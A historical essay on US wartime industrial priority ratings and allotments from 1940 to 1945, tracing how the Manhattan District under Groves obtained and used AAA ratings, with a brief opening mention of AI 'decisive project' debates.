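# Wartime priority powers and the Manhattan Project's command of scarce industry

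## How the United States rationed industry, 1940–1943

Priority powers give a government legal authority to tell private firms whose orders to fill first. Between 1940 and 1943 the United States built a system of ratings, allotments and direct orders that reached most of American manufacturing, and every military programme had to get its machinery and materials through it. In 1942 a project with ample funds could still fail to get a pump or a transformer, because the factory already had more orders than it could fill, price controls limited what a buyer could offer, and federal rules determined which orders the factory filled first.

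The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, came to this system late. From August 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers ran it through the Manhattan District. The District had to build plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium by raising its share of the rare isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It also had to build reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, the other possible bomb material, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design and assemble the weapons. The plants needed the same kinds of supplies as shipyards, aircraft works and synthetic rubber plants, including pumps, valves, motors, transformers, steel and copper.

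People who write about artificial intelligence now cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent for a "decisive project", an effort to build a technology that would give its owner a lasting advantage over all rivals. If building the bomb depended on legal power over other people's factories, a private company or a hidden programme without that power might be unable to carry out such a project with AI.

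### More orders than factories

The American economy still had slack at the end of 1941, when five million people were unemployed, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996). That slack disappeared as war production rose from 10 per cent of total output in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1943 (*The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*). Orders ran far ahead of production. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war within about six months of the country's entry, and another $60 billion in the next four months. The Army, the Navy and the other purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942 alone. That was more than the economy had produced in its best previous year, according to *Defensive War*, part of the federal government's official history of its wartime administration. Manufacturers signed contracts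 even when their plants were full, hoping to expand or find some other way out later.

The programmes then competed for the same materials. The Navy took aluminium needed for aircraft, synthetic rubber plants took valves needed for escort vessels, and pipelines took steel needed for ships and railways. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, recounts that scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped for short periods during the summer and autumn of 1942 because materials had ceased to arrive. In January 1942 government statisticians had already added up the services' programmes for that year and got about $60 billion, against an estimate of about $40 billion for what industry could make. Industry beat the estimate by 10 per cent but still fell far short of the programmes.

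Military buyers could not settle these conflicts by offering more money, because they all had virtually unlimited appropriations and could offer generous terms. In the wider economy, the Office of Price Administration, which received statutory power over prices early in 1942, restrained bidding. Price was not a factor in the rules that determined which of two military orders a manufacturer had to fill first.

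### The Act of 1940 and the letter ratings

Those rules rested on an Act of Congress of 28 June 1940. It authorised the President to give Army and Navy orders precedence over private orders, as the Manhattan District (1947) explained in the official history of its priorities programme. Congress widened the power in several later Acts.

The government rationed industry using priority ratings, officially called "preference ratings". A rating was a code on a purchase order that showed the manufacturer which orders to fill first. The first codes used the letters A, B and C, each with ten grades. If a manufacturer could not deliver both an A-1 order and an A-2 order on time, he filled the A-1 order first.

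Three features gave the code its force. First, with a few exceptions, a manufacturer had to accept a rated order, even if it delayed lower-rated work he had already promised. Second, he could pass the rating on to his suppliers. A shipyard holding a rated contract for a destroyer could put the same rating on its order for pumps, the pump maker could put it on his order for castings, and so on down to the last supplier of materials. Without this right, the shipyard could have put the destroyer first and still had to wait for the pumps. Third, violators could be prosecuted, although *Defensive War* describes enforcement as mostly administration and persuasion, with only a few test cases in court.

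By early 1942 the ladder had grown. In the Army and Navy Munitions Board's *Priorities Instructions* (1942), which went out to military purchasing officers in February, the grades ran in this order:

- AA
- A-1-a, A-1-b and so on to A-1-k
- A-2 to A-10
- BB
- B-1 to B-8

Purchasing officers could assign grades A-1-a to A-1-j themselves by looking up the item in a directive. Twenty-millimetre aircraft guns, for instance, were A-1-a. To get a higher grade than the one listed, an officer had to apply to Washington, naming the contractor, stating the military necessity, identifying the supplier's other orders that were delaying his, and describing what he had already tried. In an urgent case he could telephone, but the official who answered would normally have to consult the other services and ring back. Each order graded AA, the top grade, also needed approval from the civilian authorities.

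The same instructions set out how a plant should sequence its work. Rated orders came before unrated ones and higher ratings before lower ones, though only as far as necessary to meet the promised delivery dates. Between orders with equal ratings, the one with the earlier delivery date came first, and if the dates were the same, the one with the earlier rating. A manufacturer could not divert items due for completion within 15 days from an order rated A-10 or better to a new order with a higher rating, unless the new order was rated AA.

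### The War Production Board and the military rating agencies

The Office of Production Management, an agency with two heads, administered most of this until January 1942. On 16 January President Roosevelt replaced it with the War Production Board (WPB). He gave its chairman, Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at the retailer Sears, all his own powers over industrial production, priorities and materials. The board's other members only advised Nelson.

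On paper Nelson could have run military purchasing as well, but he feared that a new buying organisation would lose time, so he left contracts with the Army, the Navy and the other agencies that already placed them. He also left most military ratings with the Army and Navy Munitions Board (ANMB), a joint body of the two services chaired by the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. ANMB rated the orders of the Army, the Navy, the merchant shipbuilding programme, several allied governments and some smaller agencies, including the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian body in charge of atomic research before the Army came in. Everybody else applied to the WPB for ratings, and it received as many as 130,000 applications a week in June 1942.

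In February 1942, the Army brought nearly all its purchasing, apart from specialised aircraft, under the Services of Supply, a new command led by General Brehon Somervell and later renamed the Army Service Forces. The command included the Corps of Engineers and, in practice, ANMB. The Navy took only a limited part in this joint board, which never moved out of the War Department, and *Defensive War* calls it in reality an agency of Somervell's office. Army officers seeking a better rating for a construction project therefore went up their own chain of command to a board that the War Department dominated. This helped, but officers running every other Army programme could take the same route.

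### Priority inflation

Ratings lose value as more orders receive them. Contemporaries called this priority inflation, and it had begun before Pearl Harbor. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) records that in November 1941, 97.5 per cent of the copper then under allocation went to orders rated between A-1 and A-10. At that rate, 44,000 tons would be left in all of 1942 for every other use in the country, which had consumed about a million tons in 1940. An A rating therefore put a copper buyer ahead of almost nobody, and only the grade within the A class still mattered. The agency concluded that ratings alone could no longer control the flow of scarce materials in all cases.

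Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, attribute the inflation of priority ratings to the incentives of the people who assigned them. An official who gave a contract the top rating could not be blamed if it came in late, so he gave every contract the top rating. Prime contractors, who could rate their own subcontracts, did the same.

The system had safeguards against this. A certificate was void without a specific delivery date, and "as soon as possible" did not count as one. Contractors could extend a rating only to the quantities the contract required. A supplier who filled an AA order from stock could use only an A-1-a rating to restock. ANMB kept a copy of every certificate and reviewed it for errors. But these checks applied to one certificate at a time, and the system had no step for adding up the certificates and comparing the total with the supply. The WPB had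 a committee that divided materials among programmes quarter by quarter, but the officers who issued ratings paid little attention to its figures. Their ratings also had no expiry date.

As a result, holders of military contracts had the right to take more material than existed. *Defensive War* uses the phrase of the time for what a rating had become, a "hunting license". It allowed the holder to look for steel, but he had to compete for it with nearly everybody else, because nearly every order was rated A-1. In the view of the official history, Nelson made matters worse in March 1942 by delegating the whole system of military ratings to ANMB, which soon caused the system to collapse.

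Officials responded by adding grades at the top. They had already divided A-1 into lettered sub-grades during 1941. In February 1942 AA was the emergency rating, and the WPB had to approve each use, but AA soon lost its special status. By 25 July there was a numbered AA series for whole programmes, and the bomb project received AA-3 as the base rating for all its ordinary orders. The emergency grade was now AAA, meant for individual orders. After a later insertion, the top grades were, in descending order, AAA, AA-1, AA-2, AA-2X and AA-3. The Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942), a weekly government bulletin, carried an item on 29 September about the use of AAA "in emergencies to prevent stoppage of production". The bomb project obtained authority to issue AAA ratings itself that month. Given what had happened to the earlier grades, AAA was likely to keep its value only if few others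 could use it.

### The Production Requirements Plan

The WPB first tried to remedy the problem by rationing materials plant by plant. Under the Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer filed a return with Washington listing its products and their ratings, the scarce materials it used for them, its stocks, its order book and its needs for the coming months. The Board's staff added up the returns, compared the totals with the expected supply and divided each material among the main programmes. They then cut each manufacturer's request to fit and told it how much steel, copper, aluminium and other scarce materials it could buy in the coming quarter.

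This added up the demand for materials, which the rating system had not done. It also let the Board coordinate materials, so that a plant whose copper it had cut would not receive steel the plant could no longer use. It took stocks into account, which mattered because the returns revealed large hoards. The Board still decided which rating a manufacturer could use on his purchases, but prime contractors could no longer hand out ratings for raw materials as they pleased.

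Some firms had used the plan voluntarily since December 1941, and on 2 June 1942 the WPB made it mandatory for the metal industries. The two parts of the official history differ on how widely it applied. *Defensive War* gives about 30,000 plants from the third quarter of 1942, while *Full Tide of War* gives about 10,000 larger contractors from October.

The Army Service Forces and some large manufacturers attacked the plan as unworkable. A valve manufacturer seldom knew whether a given valve would go into a destroyer or a refinery, so he could not say which programme his steel served. New contracts or changes in the military programme would upset steel allotments based on the previous quarter's order books. Critics also imagined a lost form closing a plant that made a vital bombsight part. The plan's defenders replied that the Board would hold back a reserve for errors and emergencies, and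 that new contracts would bring new allotments. Both sides had reasonable arguments, but the official history notes that the Army's motives were mixed, because the plan would have replaced the military rating system that ANMB had built. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, drawing on an earlier study, add that the plan had too few staff and that they had too little time to get organised.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

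In September 1942 Nelson moved Eberstadt from the ANMB to the WPB. Eberstadt put the rival camps in a locked room with British advisers, who had flown over to describe their own system for steel, and came out with a compromise. Nelson presented it on 2 November as the Controlled Materials Plan (CMP). It took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and became compulsory on 1 July.

CMP controlled only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that hardly anybody could make munitions without one of them. A programme that received less steel would have to shrink, and its demand for labour, rubber and machine time would shrink with it. The unit of control was the "claimant agency", a government body that spoke for a group of users. There were seven at first, among them the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission. By August 1943, when the U.S. Naval Institute published an account of the system,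 there were fourteen. A ton of steel for a Navy ship would pass through the plan like this:

1. The Navy forecast how much steel, copper and aluminium its whole programme would need and sent the figures to the WPB.
2. The Board set the forecasts of all the agencies against the expected output of the mills. Its Requirements Committee, on which the agencies sat, then decided how much each would get for the quarter.
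3. The Navy received a lump sum of each metal, smaller than it had asked for, and trimmed its programme to fit.
4. It divided the sum among its prime contractors. The shipyard's share came with an allotment number, which identified the programme and the month and worked as a ration ticket.
5. The shipyard kept what it needed for the hull and passed on part of its allotment, with the number, to the firm that made the boilers. That firm could do the same with its own suppliers.
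6. Whoever finally bought the steel put the allotment number on the order. The mill honoured the order and reported its shipments to the Board.

Cheating carried a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both. Some manufacturers sold to so many kinds of customer that nobody could trace their metal to a single agency. These manufacturers got their allotments directly from the WPB, and their goods were called "B products". Allotments for "A products", which were made under a traceable chain of government contracts, followed the steps above.

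Under the plan, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, 27.5 per cent more than the expected supply, according to figures that Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce. The agencies had reason to ask for too much, since they knew the Board would cut their requests. The Board allotted 16.9 million tons, still 9.9 per cent more than it expected the mills to make, apparently to keep the mills under pressure. The excess did little harm because some allotments went unused. In the previous quarter the agencies had passed on only 93.2 per cent of the carbon steel they received.

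Unlike a rating, an allotment specified a quantity and a period, and all the allotments together came to roughly the amount of metal that existed. *Full Tide of War* describes the change as a move from a queue to a ration. The plan was also less centralised than the one before it, since the Board no longer decided what each plant received. Economic historians dispute whether the plan raised output.

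CMP left a large gap in the supply of components. For many of the most urgent programmes, valves, motors, pumps, compressors, bearings and heat exchangers were relatively scarcer than metal, and manufacturers still filled orders for them by priority rating. A shipyard could therefore have all the steel it was entitled to and still wait for valves. By then many orders again shared the same rating, and a manufacturer with more AA-1 orders than he could fill had to take them by date of receipt. The Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships a year away from launching while an urgent Army order that had arrived later waited. The component shortage lasted through at least half of 1943, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). The Manhattan District was equipping its plants during these months, and such components made up much of what it had to buy.

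### The five instruments

By the middle of 1943 a buyer dealt with several controls at once. The Manhattan District's own history lists five.

| Instrument | Applied to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rating | A purchase order | Set the order's place in the manufacturer's queue |
| Urgency standing | An order for machine tools | Set the buyer's place in the queue for the armed forces' share, three quarters of all machine tools |
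| Production schedule | A manufacturer of scarce products | Froze the sequence of deliveries for a fixed period |
| CMP allotment | An agency, then its contractors | Gave the right to buy a set quantity of steel, copper or aluminium |
| Directive | One named manufacturer | Ordered a particular item at a stated time, whatever the ratings |

Every factory expansion depended on machine tools, the lathes and presses that cut and shape metal, so they had their own ranking, which ANMB published as a numbered list. Urgency standing on that list is easily confused with the urgency rating, a separate ranking of programmes and plants that officials used, among other things, to decide who got scarce workers.

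The War Production Board (WPB) responded to the component shortage by freezing production schedules. Its General Scheduling Order of 26 February 1943 grouped critical components by scarcity. For the scarcest group, a buyer needed the Board's permission to place an order, and the Board could choose the plant. For the next group, a manufacturer could deliver only on a schedule that the Board had approved. Once the Board froze a schedule, a new priority rating, however high, did not change it. The freeze was meant to let plants run long batches without a new emergency stopping the line every few days.

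The War Production Board could override a frozen schedule with a directive, a written order to one firm. A directive could insert a job, move a job forward or transfer goods from one programme to another. The Board used directives for components of escort vessels and landing craft, and to settle conflicts that the ratings could not resolve.

One control could not replace another. A buyer who wanted a transformer in 1943 needed its maker to hold an allotment of copper and steel, since even a top rating was useless without the metal. The buyer also needed a rating good enough to get the job onto the factory floor, because the allotment did not shorten the wait there. If the maker's schedule was frozen, the buyer needed a directive as well. Even the directive, the strongest of the five controls, only rearranged what the plant already had in hand.

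### An invented example: ten pumps a month

An imaginary plant makes 10 pumps a month, the most it can. At the start of month one it has orders for 60 pumps: 20 rated AA-1, 15 rated AA-2, 15 rated AA-3 and 10 rated A-1-a. Every customer wants delivery at once, so the plant cannot rank the orders by delivery date. A new customer now orders 5 pumps.

If the new order is rated AA-3, it goes behind the older AA-3 order and ahead of the A-1-a order. The plant makes fifty other pumps first, and the new customer gets his five in the middle of month six. If the order is rated AAA, the plant makes it first, and the customer gets his pumps in the middle of month one. This example assumes that AAA orders could displace work within 15 days of completion, as AA orders could in February 1942. The table gives each order's completion date.

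| Order | Pumps | New order rated AA-3 | New order rated AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order | 5 | Middle of month 6 | Middle of month 1 |
| AA-1 | 20 | End of month 2 | Middle of month 3 |
| AA-2 | 15 | Middle of month 4 | End of month 4 |
| Older AA-3 | 15 | End of month 5 | Middle of month 6 |
| A-1-a | 10 | Middle of month 7 | Middle of month 7 |

The plant finishes all 65 pumps in the middle of month seven in both cases. The higher rating brings 5 pumps forward by five months each, a gain of 25 pump-months, and pushes 50 others back by half a month each, a loss of 25 pump-months. The gain and loss are equal because the rating reorders the queue without adding capacity. The A-1-a customer, at the bottom of the queue, loses half a month to the newcomer whether the newcomer is rated AA-3 or AAA. The upgrade therefore delays only the three customers with AA ratings, whose programmes the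 government had ranked as more urgent than the A-1-a customer's.

Delaying the AA-1 pumps by half a month may matter little compared with finishing a bomb plant, but it may matter a lot if the pumps were for escort vessels in a submarine war. The effect also spreads beyond one factory, because the pump maker can extend the AAA rating to his foundry, where it moves his castings ahead of other orders. A rating could eventually help a plant grow by getting it new machine tools, but machine-tool makers had queues too, so some other plant then waited longer for its tools.

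The same example can show the effect of inflation in the ratings. Suppose the four older customers had all obtained AAA ratings before the new one arrived with his. Because the ratings were equal, the plant would fill the orders by the date of each rating. Even with the highest rating in the system, the new customer would get his five pumps in the middle of month seven, a month later than with an AA-3 rating in the original queue.

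## How Groves obtained the AAA rating, July–September 1942

President Roosevelt had wanted the bomb project to move quickly since at least March 1942, when he returned a progress report to Vannevar Bush, head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, with a short note. He told Bush to push the work "with due regard to time" and had no objection to handing it to the War Department if Bush was sure the department could keep it absolutely secret (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). He did not mention materials or the programmes that might have to give them up.

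The scientists raised that problem in May. James Conant, the president of Harvard, chaired the committee under Bush that supervised atomic research. Its members recommended pursuing all the methods of making bomb material then under study, if the urgency of getting a bomb justified an all-out effort. Conant told the writer Stephane Groueff in 1965 that only the President could have decided whether it did, because only he had the facts to weigh the bomb against the rest of the war (*James B. Conant's Interview*, Nuclear Museum). Conant did not know whether Roosevelt had weighed them, and thought he might have decided off the top of his head.

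### What Roosevelt approved in June

In June 1942 Roosevelt received a formal report on the project, which the Army Chief of Staff, the Secretary of War and the Vice President had already approved. According to the report, an explosion equal to many thousands of tons of TNT might be possible, and any of four methods might produce the material for it. Roosevelt approved the report, including two recommendations on priorities that the Manhattan District later reprinted in its official history.

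The proposal was to give the highest priority to the plant or plants that showed the most promise and whose demand for critical materials would have "the least serious effect on other urgent programs". Even those plants would have to wait until their detailed plans and designs were far enough along. The other plants would get a rating only after officials had compared their bills of material, the itemised lists of what each would consume, with the needs of other urgent programmes.

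An official rating the project in July could therefore have cited the June report to support either a high or a modest rating. The President had endorsed the highest priority, but for plants that nobody had yet chosen or designed, and with a warning that they might harm other programmes.

### Why Marshall and Nichols settled for AA-3

Colonel James Marshall ran the project for the Army that summer, with Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols as his deputy. The ANMB verbally gave them a base rating of AA-3 on about 13 July. On 23 July Nichols wrote to Colonel Joseph Phillips at the ANMB to confirm it, asking for a "blanket preference rating" for the project, then under the cover name D.S.M. (Development of Substitute Materials). Phillips authorised AA-3 the same day, but signed as chief of the priorities branch in the Services of Supply, the Army command that in practice ran the joint board. The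 District's history also gives 25 July as the date of the rating, but the letter and the reply are both dated 23 July.

AA-3 gave the project no advantage over other builders because, according to the Manhattan District, all war construction projects had a similar rating in 1942. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had closed AA-1 and AA-2 to construction and kept them for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, synthetic rubber and high-octane petrol. A uranium plant was rated as construction, so its orders ranked below those of all these programmes.

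The District's official history, completed five years later, presents AA-3 as a sensible choice for three reasons: the higher grades were not open to construction, an ordinary rating helped to conceal how unusual the project was, and the District could seek better ratings for the few items that needed them. These reasons may have carried weight in July 1942, but the District had some interest in presenting a setback as a deliberate choice. Marshall also had little basis for seeking a higher rating, because the June report had made the highest priority depend on designs he did not yet have.

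Other accounts put more of the responsibility on Marshall. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes him and his Army superiors as inclined to move cautiously, citing his delay in buying the production site in Tennessee. Conant told Groueff that Marshall had tried but "couldn't get the priorities", and that the project was about to bog down without them. He thought this was why General Wilhelm Styer, chief of staff of the Services of Supply, decided to bring in somebody else, but he advised Groueff to check this with Groves. By September, if Groueff's later book is right, Nichols had a draft letter asking for AAA. That would suggest that he and Marshall had accepted AA-3 because they could get it, though they did not think it was enough.

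### The meeting with Nelson

On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge of the project. He was deputy chief of the Corps of Engineers' construction division, so he knew the ratings that builders received. *Book Summaries*, an anonymous digest of his memoir, reports that he saw the lack of a high rating as the project's greatest obstacle.

*Don Wilson Gets The Groves Treatment* (Cook, 2019) quotes the best-known account of what Groves did next, from Groueff's book *Manhattan Project*. Groves complained to Nichols about the AA-3 rating, and Nichols agreed and showed him the draft letter asking the WPB for AAA. Groves pushed it aside, wrote a new letter addressed to himself for Donald Nelson to sign, had it typed, and took it to Nelson's office.

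Nelson read it and refused, saying that too many other vital projects were already desperate for better ratings. Groves stood up to leave and told him he would have to recommend that the President abandon the project, because the WPB would not cooperate with the President's wishes. Nelson signed a few minutes later.

Cook quotes a passage from Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, in which Groves wrote that he would never know why Nelson gave in so easily. Groves was bluffing, because he would have been "most unwilling" to take the dispute to Roosevelt, which would have meant admitting frustration so early in a job that was his to do.

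All of this is recollection, recorded some twenty years later. Groueff interviewed Groves and appears to have drawn on Nichols too, but the dialogue can hardly be exact, and Groueff's version favours Groves. Conant, who heard about the struggle from a distance, remembered it more vaguely and somewhat differently. He thought Groves had needed to go over somebody's head and might have gone to the President.

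### What Nelson signed

Nelson's letter to Groves confirms the outcome of the meeting. It is dated 19 September, two days after Groves took over, which agrees with the Department of Energy history's account that he secured a higher rating within two days. Nelson wrote that he was "in full accord with the prompt delegation of power" by the ANMB, through Groves, to the District Engineer, who headed the Manhattan District. The District Engineer could then assign AAA, or a lower rating if that was enough, to items he could not otherwise get in time.

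The wording fits the story that Groves wrote the letter. Nelson was writing to the officer who would benefit, endorsing a step that another agency had not yet taken and urging that it happen promptly. A second piece of evidence is a January 1944 letter in which Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, reminded Nelson that in September 1942 he had declared himself "fully convinced" that the project needed the utmost help with priorities. Neither letter confirms that Nelson first refused or that Groves threatened him.

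The story also overstates what Groves obtained from Nelson. Nelson had handed the rating of military orders to the ANMB in March, so his consent removed an obstacle but did not give Groves authority to use the AAA rating. That authority came a week later, on 26 September, in a letter from Brigadier General Theron Weaver, director of the resources division in the Services of Supply, writing by command of General Somervell. Weaver quoted Nelson's sentence in full and added restrictions that Nelson had not asked for.

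### The terms of the authority

Under Weaver's letter, the District Engineer could assign AAA ratings on these terms:

- He could give the rating to particular items, where in his opinion delivery "cannot otherwise be secured in time" to complete the project.
- He had to use a lower rating if it would be enough, but he could not use AA-1 or AA-2, because the Joint Chiefs had closed them to construction.
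- He had to take care that AAA orders did not "unnecessarily nor unduly" hold back important programmes with high ratings from the Joint Chiefs, such as landing craft and aircraft.
- He had to report every use in writing within 24 hours, with a reasonable statement of the facts that justified it.

The most valuable words in the grant were "in his opinion", because they let the District Engineer, who was still Marshall, use the emergency rating on his own judgment and explain afterwards. Other purchasing officers needed Washington's approval first. Weaver's staff would give Marshall's reports the same routine check as other officers' applications for AAA, but the rating would already be in force. The Manhattan District described the delegation as the only one of its kind. Weaver also set no limit on the number or value of AAA orders and no expiry date for the authority.

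But he had not defined "unduly". Every AAA order delayed somebody, and the District could not know in advance which delays its critics would call undue. Eberstadt of the ANMB had warned Groves not to misuse the rating. In a memorandum to Bush, apparently written in October 1942, Conant reported that the priority was "not as sweet as we had imagined", though he thought Groves would do the best he could within Eberstadt's limits. When Conant reread the memorandum in 1965, he asked what would have counted as misuse, and called it an important point that people had since forgotten.

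The District imposed the same restraint on its own staff. On 16 October 1942 it told its area engineers, the officers in charge of individual sites, to send requests for "out-of-line" ratings, meaning ratings above the project's own, to Washington only after they and their contractors had exhausted every means of getting the goods themselves. They were to follow this instruction "literally". By August 1943 the District's written procedures allowed AA-1 and AAA ratings only for specific bottleneck items, and an officer had to sign each request. These rules were needed to make Weaver's conditions effective, because contractors who knew they were working on a top-priority job had every reason to ask for higher ratings.

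### The missing grades below AAA

Weaver had told the District Engineer to use a rating lower than AAA, the highest in the country, wherever one would be enough. But he then excluded AA-1 and AA-2, the two grades immediately below AAA and the ones most likely to be enough. If AA-3 failed, the District had to go straight to AAA.

Suppose the District is the new customer at the invented pump plant and needs its five pumps by the end of month three. At AA-3 they arrive in the middle of month six, too late. At AA-1 they would arrive in the middle of month three, on time and without delaying the AA-1 customer who was there first, but the District may not use AA-1. At AAA, if the District asks for immediate delivery, it gets the pumps in the middle of month one, two months earlier than at AA-1, and the AA-1 customer waits an extra half month unnecessarily.

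A realistic delivery date on the AAA order reduced the problem, because a plant had to move a higher-rated order forward only as far as needed to meet its date. Groves maintained that the District always gave such dates. Even so, the AAA order would take precedence if the plant fell behind and had to choose between orders, and it would also take precedence at the foundry that supplied the castings.

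On 7 February 1943, Groves asked Weaver for access to the ratings between AA-2X and AAA. He quoted Nelson's phrase about "whatever lesser rating will be sufficient" and contrasted it with Weaver's exclusion of AA-1 and AA-2. He wrote that AA-3 could no longer secure satisfactory delivery on many of the project's larger orders, and cited an order that General Electric could not even schedule at that rating. He expected to place at least $20 million of orders in the next three or four months for which AA-3 and AA-2X would be too low and AAA would be excessive.

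He argued that the whole war effort would benefit if the District used AA-1 in place of AAA. That was a fair argument for orders that would otherwise have gone out at AAA. But AA-1 was also easier to justify, and the District could now use it to get ahead of other programmes in cases where it might have hesitated to use the emergency rating.

Weaver agreed on 12 February. He said that AA-2 was by then the same as AA-1, assumed that Groves had meant AA-2X, and authorised the District to issue both AA-1 and AA-2X on individual orders. The District was not to use AAA where AA-1 would secure satisfactory delivery, or AA-1 where AA-2X would. All the other limits on AAA ratings also applied to the new ones. Weaver accepted Groves's suggestion to replace the separate report on each order with a weekly statement, but he wanted copies of the rating certificates every day.

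### The project's own rating

The letter from Nelson, the head of the WPB, authorised AAA ratings for individual items. The District's ordinary orders never had an AAA rating and instead carried a base rating that rose twice. Popular accounts often leave the impression that the whole Manhattan Project was rated AAA. *Groves takes command*, an anniversary article from Los Alamos, describes Groves asking Nelson for the highest-priority rating for the District, and Groueff describes Nelson's letter as authorising AAA priority for the project.

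| From | Base rating for ordinary orders | Higher ratings the District could assign to single orders |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 1942 | AA-3 | None on its own authority |
| 26 September 1942 | AA-3 | AAA |
| 12 February 1943 | AA-3 | AA-2X, AA-1, AAA |
| 22 March 1943 | AA-2X | AA-1, AAA |
| 1 July 1944 | AA-1 | AAA |

Groves requested increases in the project's base rating to AA-2X and then to AA-1, and the WPB approved both. Neither increase moved the project ahead of other construction because, as the Manhattan District explained, other construction projects received the same increases at the same time. When the increase to AA-1 came through in 1944, the Army confirmed that it did not affect the District's authority to issue AAA ratings.

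The item-by-item rule for AAA ratings protected other programmes, and it probably served the District better than a blanket rating would have, because it preserved the rating's value. The District bought lumber, nails and cement as well as pumps and transformers. If all of these orders had gone out at AAA, a factory with several of them could not have told from the ratings which one was holding up a plant, and other agencies would have had a strong argument for demanding the same privilege.

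### Roosevelt's second order and Conant's judgement

On 26 December 1942 Roosevelt again directed, according to Patterson's letter of January 1944, that the project receive the highest priority and the highest allocations of material, equipment and personnel. The base rating nevertheless stayed at AA-3 for almost three more months. The directive told officials whom to favour when programmes competed, but they still had to turn it into codes, certificates and exceptions to the Joint Chiefs' rules. When Groves asked for AA-1 six weeks after the directive, he relied on Nelson's letter and the state of the factories' order books, and did not mention the President.

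The order did not settle the matter permanently either. Patterson wrote in 1944 because publicity for landing craft and high-octane petrol had begun to affect the District's progress. Sixteen months after Nelson had signed the letter Groves presented to him, Patterson asked Nelson to issue a statement within the WPB placing the District ahead of every other programme.

Conant gave the AAA rating more weight than most later writers have. He told Groueff it was "what the thing really all turned on", and the museum's summary of the interview describes it as one of the turning points of the project. He believed nobody could have built the bomb unless Groves had obtained a priority for workers and materials that put the project ahead of many things of immediate military importance. Conant was a careful witness who complained throughout the interview that he remembered almost nothing about 1942,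 but this was one of the few things he insisted he did remember. He also said that priorities had been Groves's worry rather than his own, and that he had seen the conflict mainly over manpower.

He also used the word "priority" loosely, to cover construction workers and scientists taken from other laboratories as well as the ratings Weaver had authorised. His testimony is therefore better evidence that the project depended on official favour in general than that it depended on AAA in particular.

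## What the AAA rating did in the factories, 1943–1945

The project's standing in Washington mattered only if it brought forward delivery dates on individual purchase orders. Contractors placed most of these orders under the supervision of Manhattan District officers. The District counted more than 55,000 railway carloads of materials and equipment shipped to Tennessee alone, and more than 12,000 pieces of construction equipment in use at one time. The goods ranged from lumber, cement and nails to new types of machinery and huge quantities of instruments that normally went only to laboratories.

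The AAA rating was for goods that would otherwise arrive too late. Most of what is known about its use comes from the Manhattan District's history of its priorities programme, finished in August 1947. One stated aim of that history was to show that the District had kept its interference with other programmes to a minimum. It contains many figures and reprinted documents, but its judgements about what was necessary are those of an interested party.

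### From purchase order to delivery

A contractor at Oak Ridge ordering valves in the spring of 1944 would put the project's base rating, then AA-2X, on the purchase order and send it to the valve maker. As soon as the order arrived, someone from the contractor or the District would ask the maker for a delivery date. If the date was early enough, the order kept its ordinary place in the queue, and the District stayed in touch to see that the maker met the date.

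If the date was too late, the District's area office collected the facts for the Washington Liaison Office, the only office that could issue an AAA rating. On the application form that the District used in 1942, applicants had to state why the goods were urgent, which other suppliers they had tried, and whose orders in the plant a higher rating would delay and by how long. That October Colonel Marshall complained that his area engineers were answering several of these questions badly. He told them to request delivery no earlier than they really needed it, and not to seek a higher rating for a whole engine when only a bolt was late.

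The Liaison Office could then respond in several ways:

- An uprating gave the order a higher rating, up to AAA.
- A diversion gave the contractor valves that the plant was already making for another customer.
- A directive from the WPB ordered the plant to make or deliver the valves by a stated date.

Officers kept visiting the plant while the work was under way. They could move part of the order to another factory, press the maker's suppliers, find workers, clear up a confusing drawing or arrange for parts to travel by air. They also gave informal talks to the workforce. For one laboratory order of 80,000 pounds of stainless steel, the District's buyers canvassed wholesale and retail warehouses over a wide area and bought two, three or four pieces at a time. The District once took a piece of manufacturing equipment that was about to go to the Soviet Union. The Soviets eventually agreed,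 and the District replaced the item before they had prepared their shipping instructions.

The District's history lists eighteen people who held key posts in the Liaison Office at various times, most of them Army officers, and seventeen areas had at least one person working on priorities. Some Liaison officers followed a single process, such as the electromagnetic plant, while others covered a city or a company. One worked at General Electric in Schenectady from June 1944. The ratings and directives gave them authority, but before using it, the officers had to find out which part was late and why.

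### How much the District rated AAA

The District issued AAA certificates worth more than $77 million. Its history gives this as the total for October 1942 to March 1946, with an average of about $2.2 million a month, but $77 million over those 42 months averages about $1.8 million. The stated average fits the 35 months from October 1942 to August 1945, when the war ended.

The history gives comparative figures for one period, October 1944 to February 1945, when the government issued $22 million of AAA ratings. The District received $9 million of this, or 41 per cent, and the rest of the Army received $5 million. All other users, including the Navy, the merchant shipbuilders and the civilian agencies, together received $8 million, less than the District alone. Yet to most officials the District's programme looked like an ordinary construction job.

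Even so, $22 million in five months was tiny compared with the more than $100 billion of contracts that the purchasing agencies had placed in half a year. AAA had avoided the inflation that ruined the earlier top ratings, and most factories with an AAA order would have had few others.

The dollar figures are only a rough guide to the rating's effect. A missing cheap part can delay an expensive machine, so a certificate for a small sum could matter a great deal. Some of the largest certificates the District issued achieved little.

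### General Electric's queue

The AAA rating could help most at plants with many competing orders. Early in 1943 the District was negotiating with General Electric for about $5 million of urgently needed equipment, to be made at five plants. More than 80 per cent of the orders at those plants already carried an AA-1 rating. The project's base rating was still AA-3, so General Electric would have had to fill those orders first, along with any rated AA-2 or AA-2X.

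Groves had to use AAA for a large part of the order, although he thought AA-1 would have been enough. Four fifths of the company's work was rated AA-1, but an early delivery date could still have put the District's order ahead of many others with that rating. With AAA, the District did not have to rely on delivery dates.

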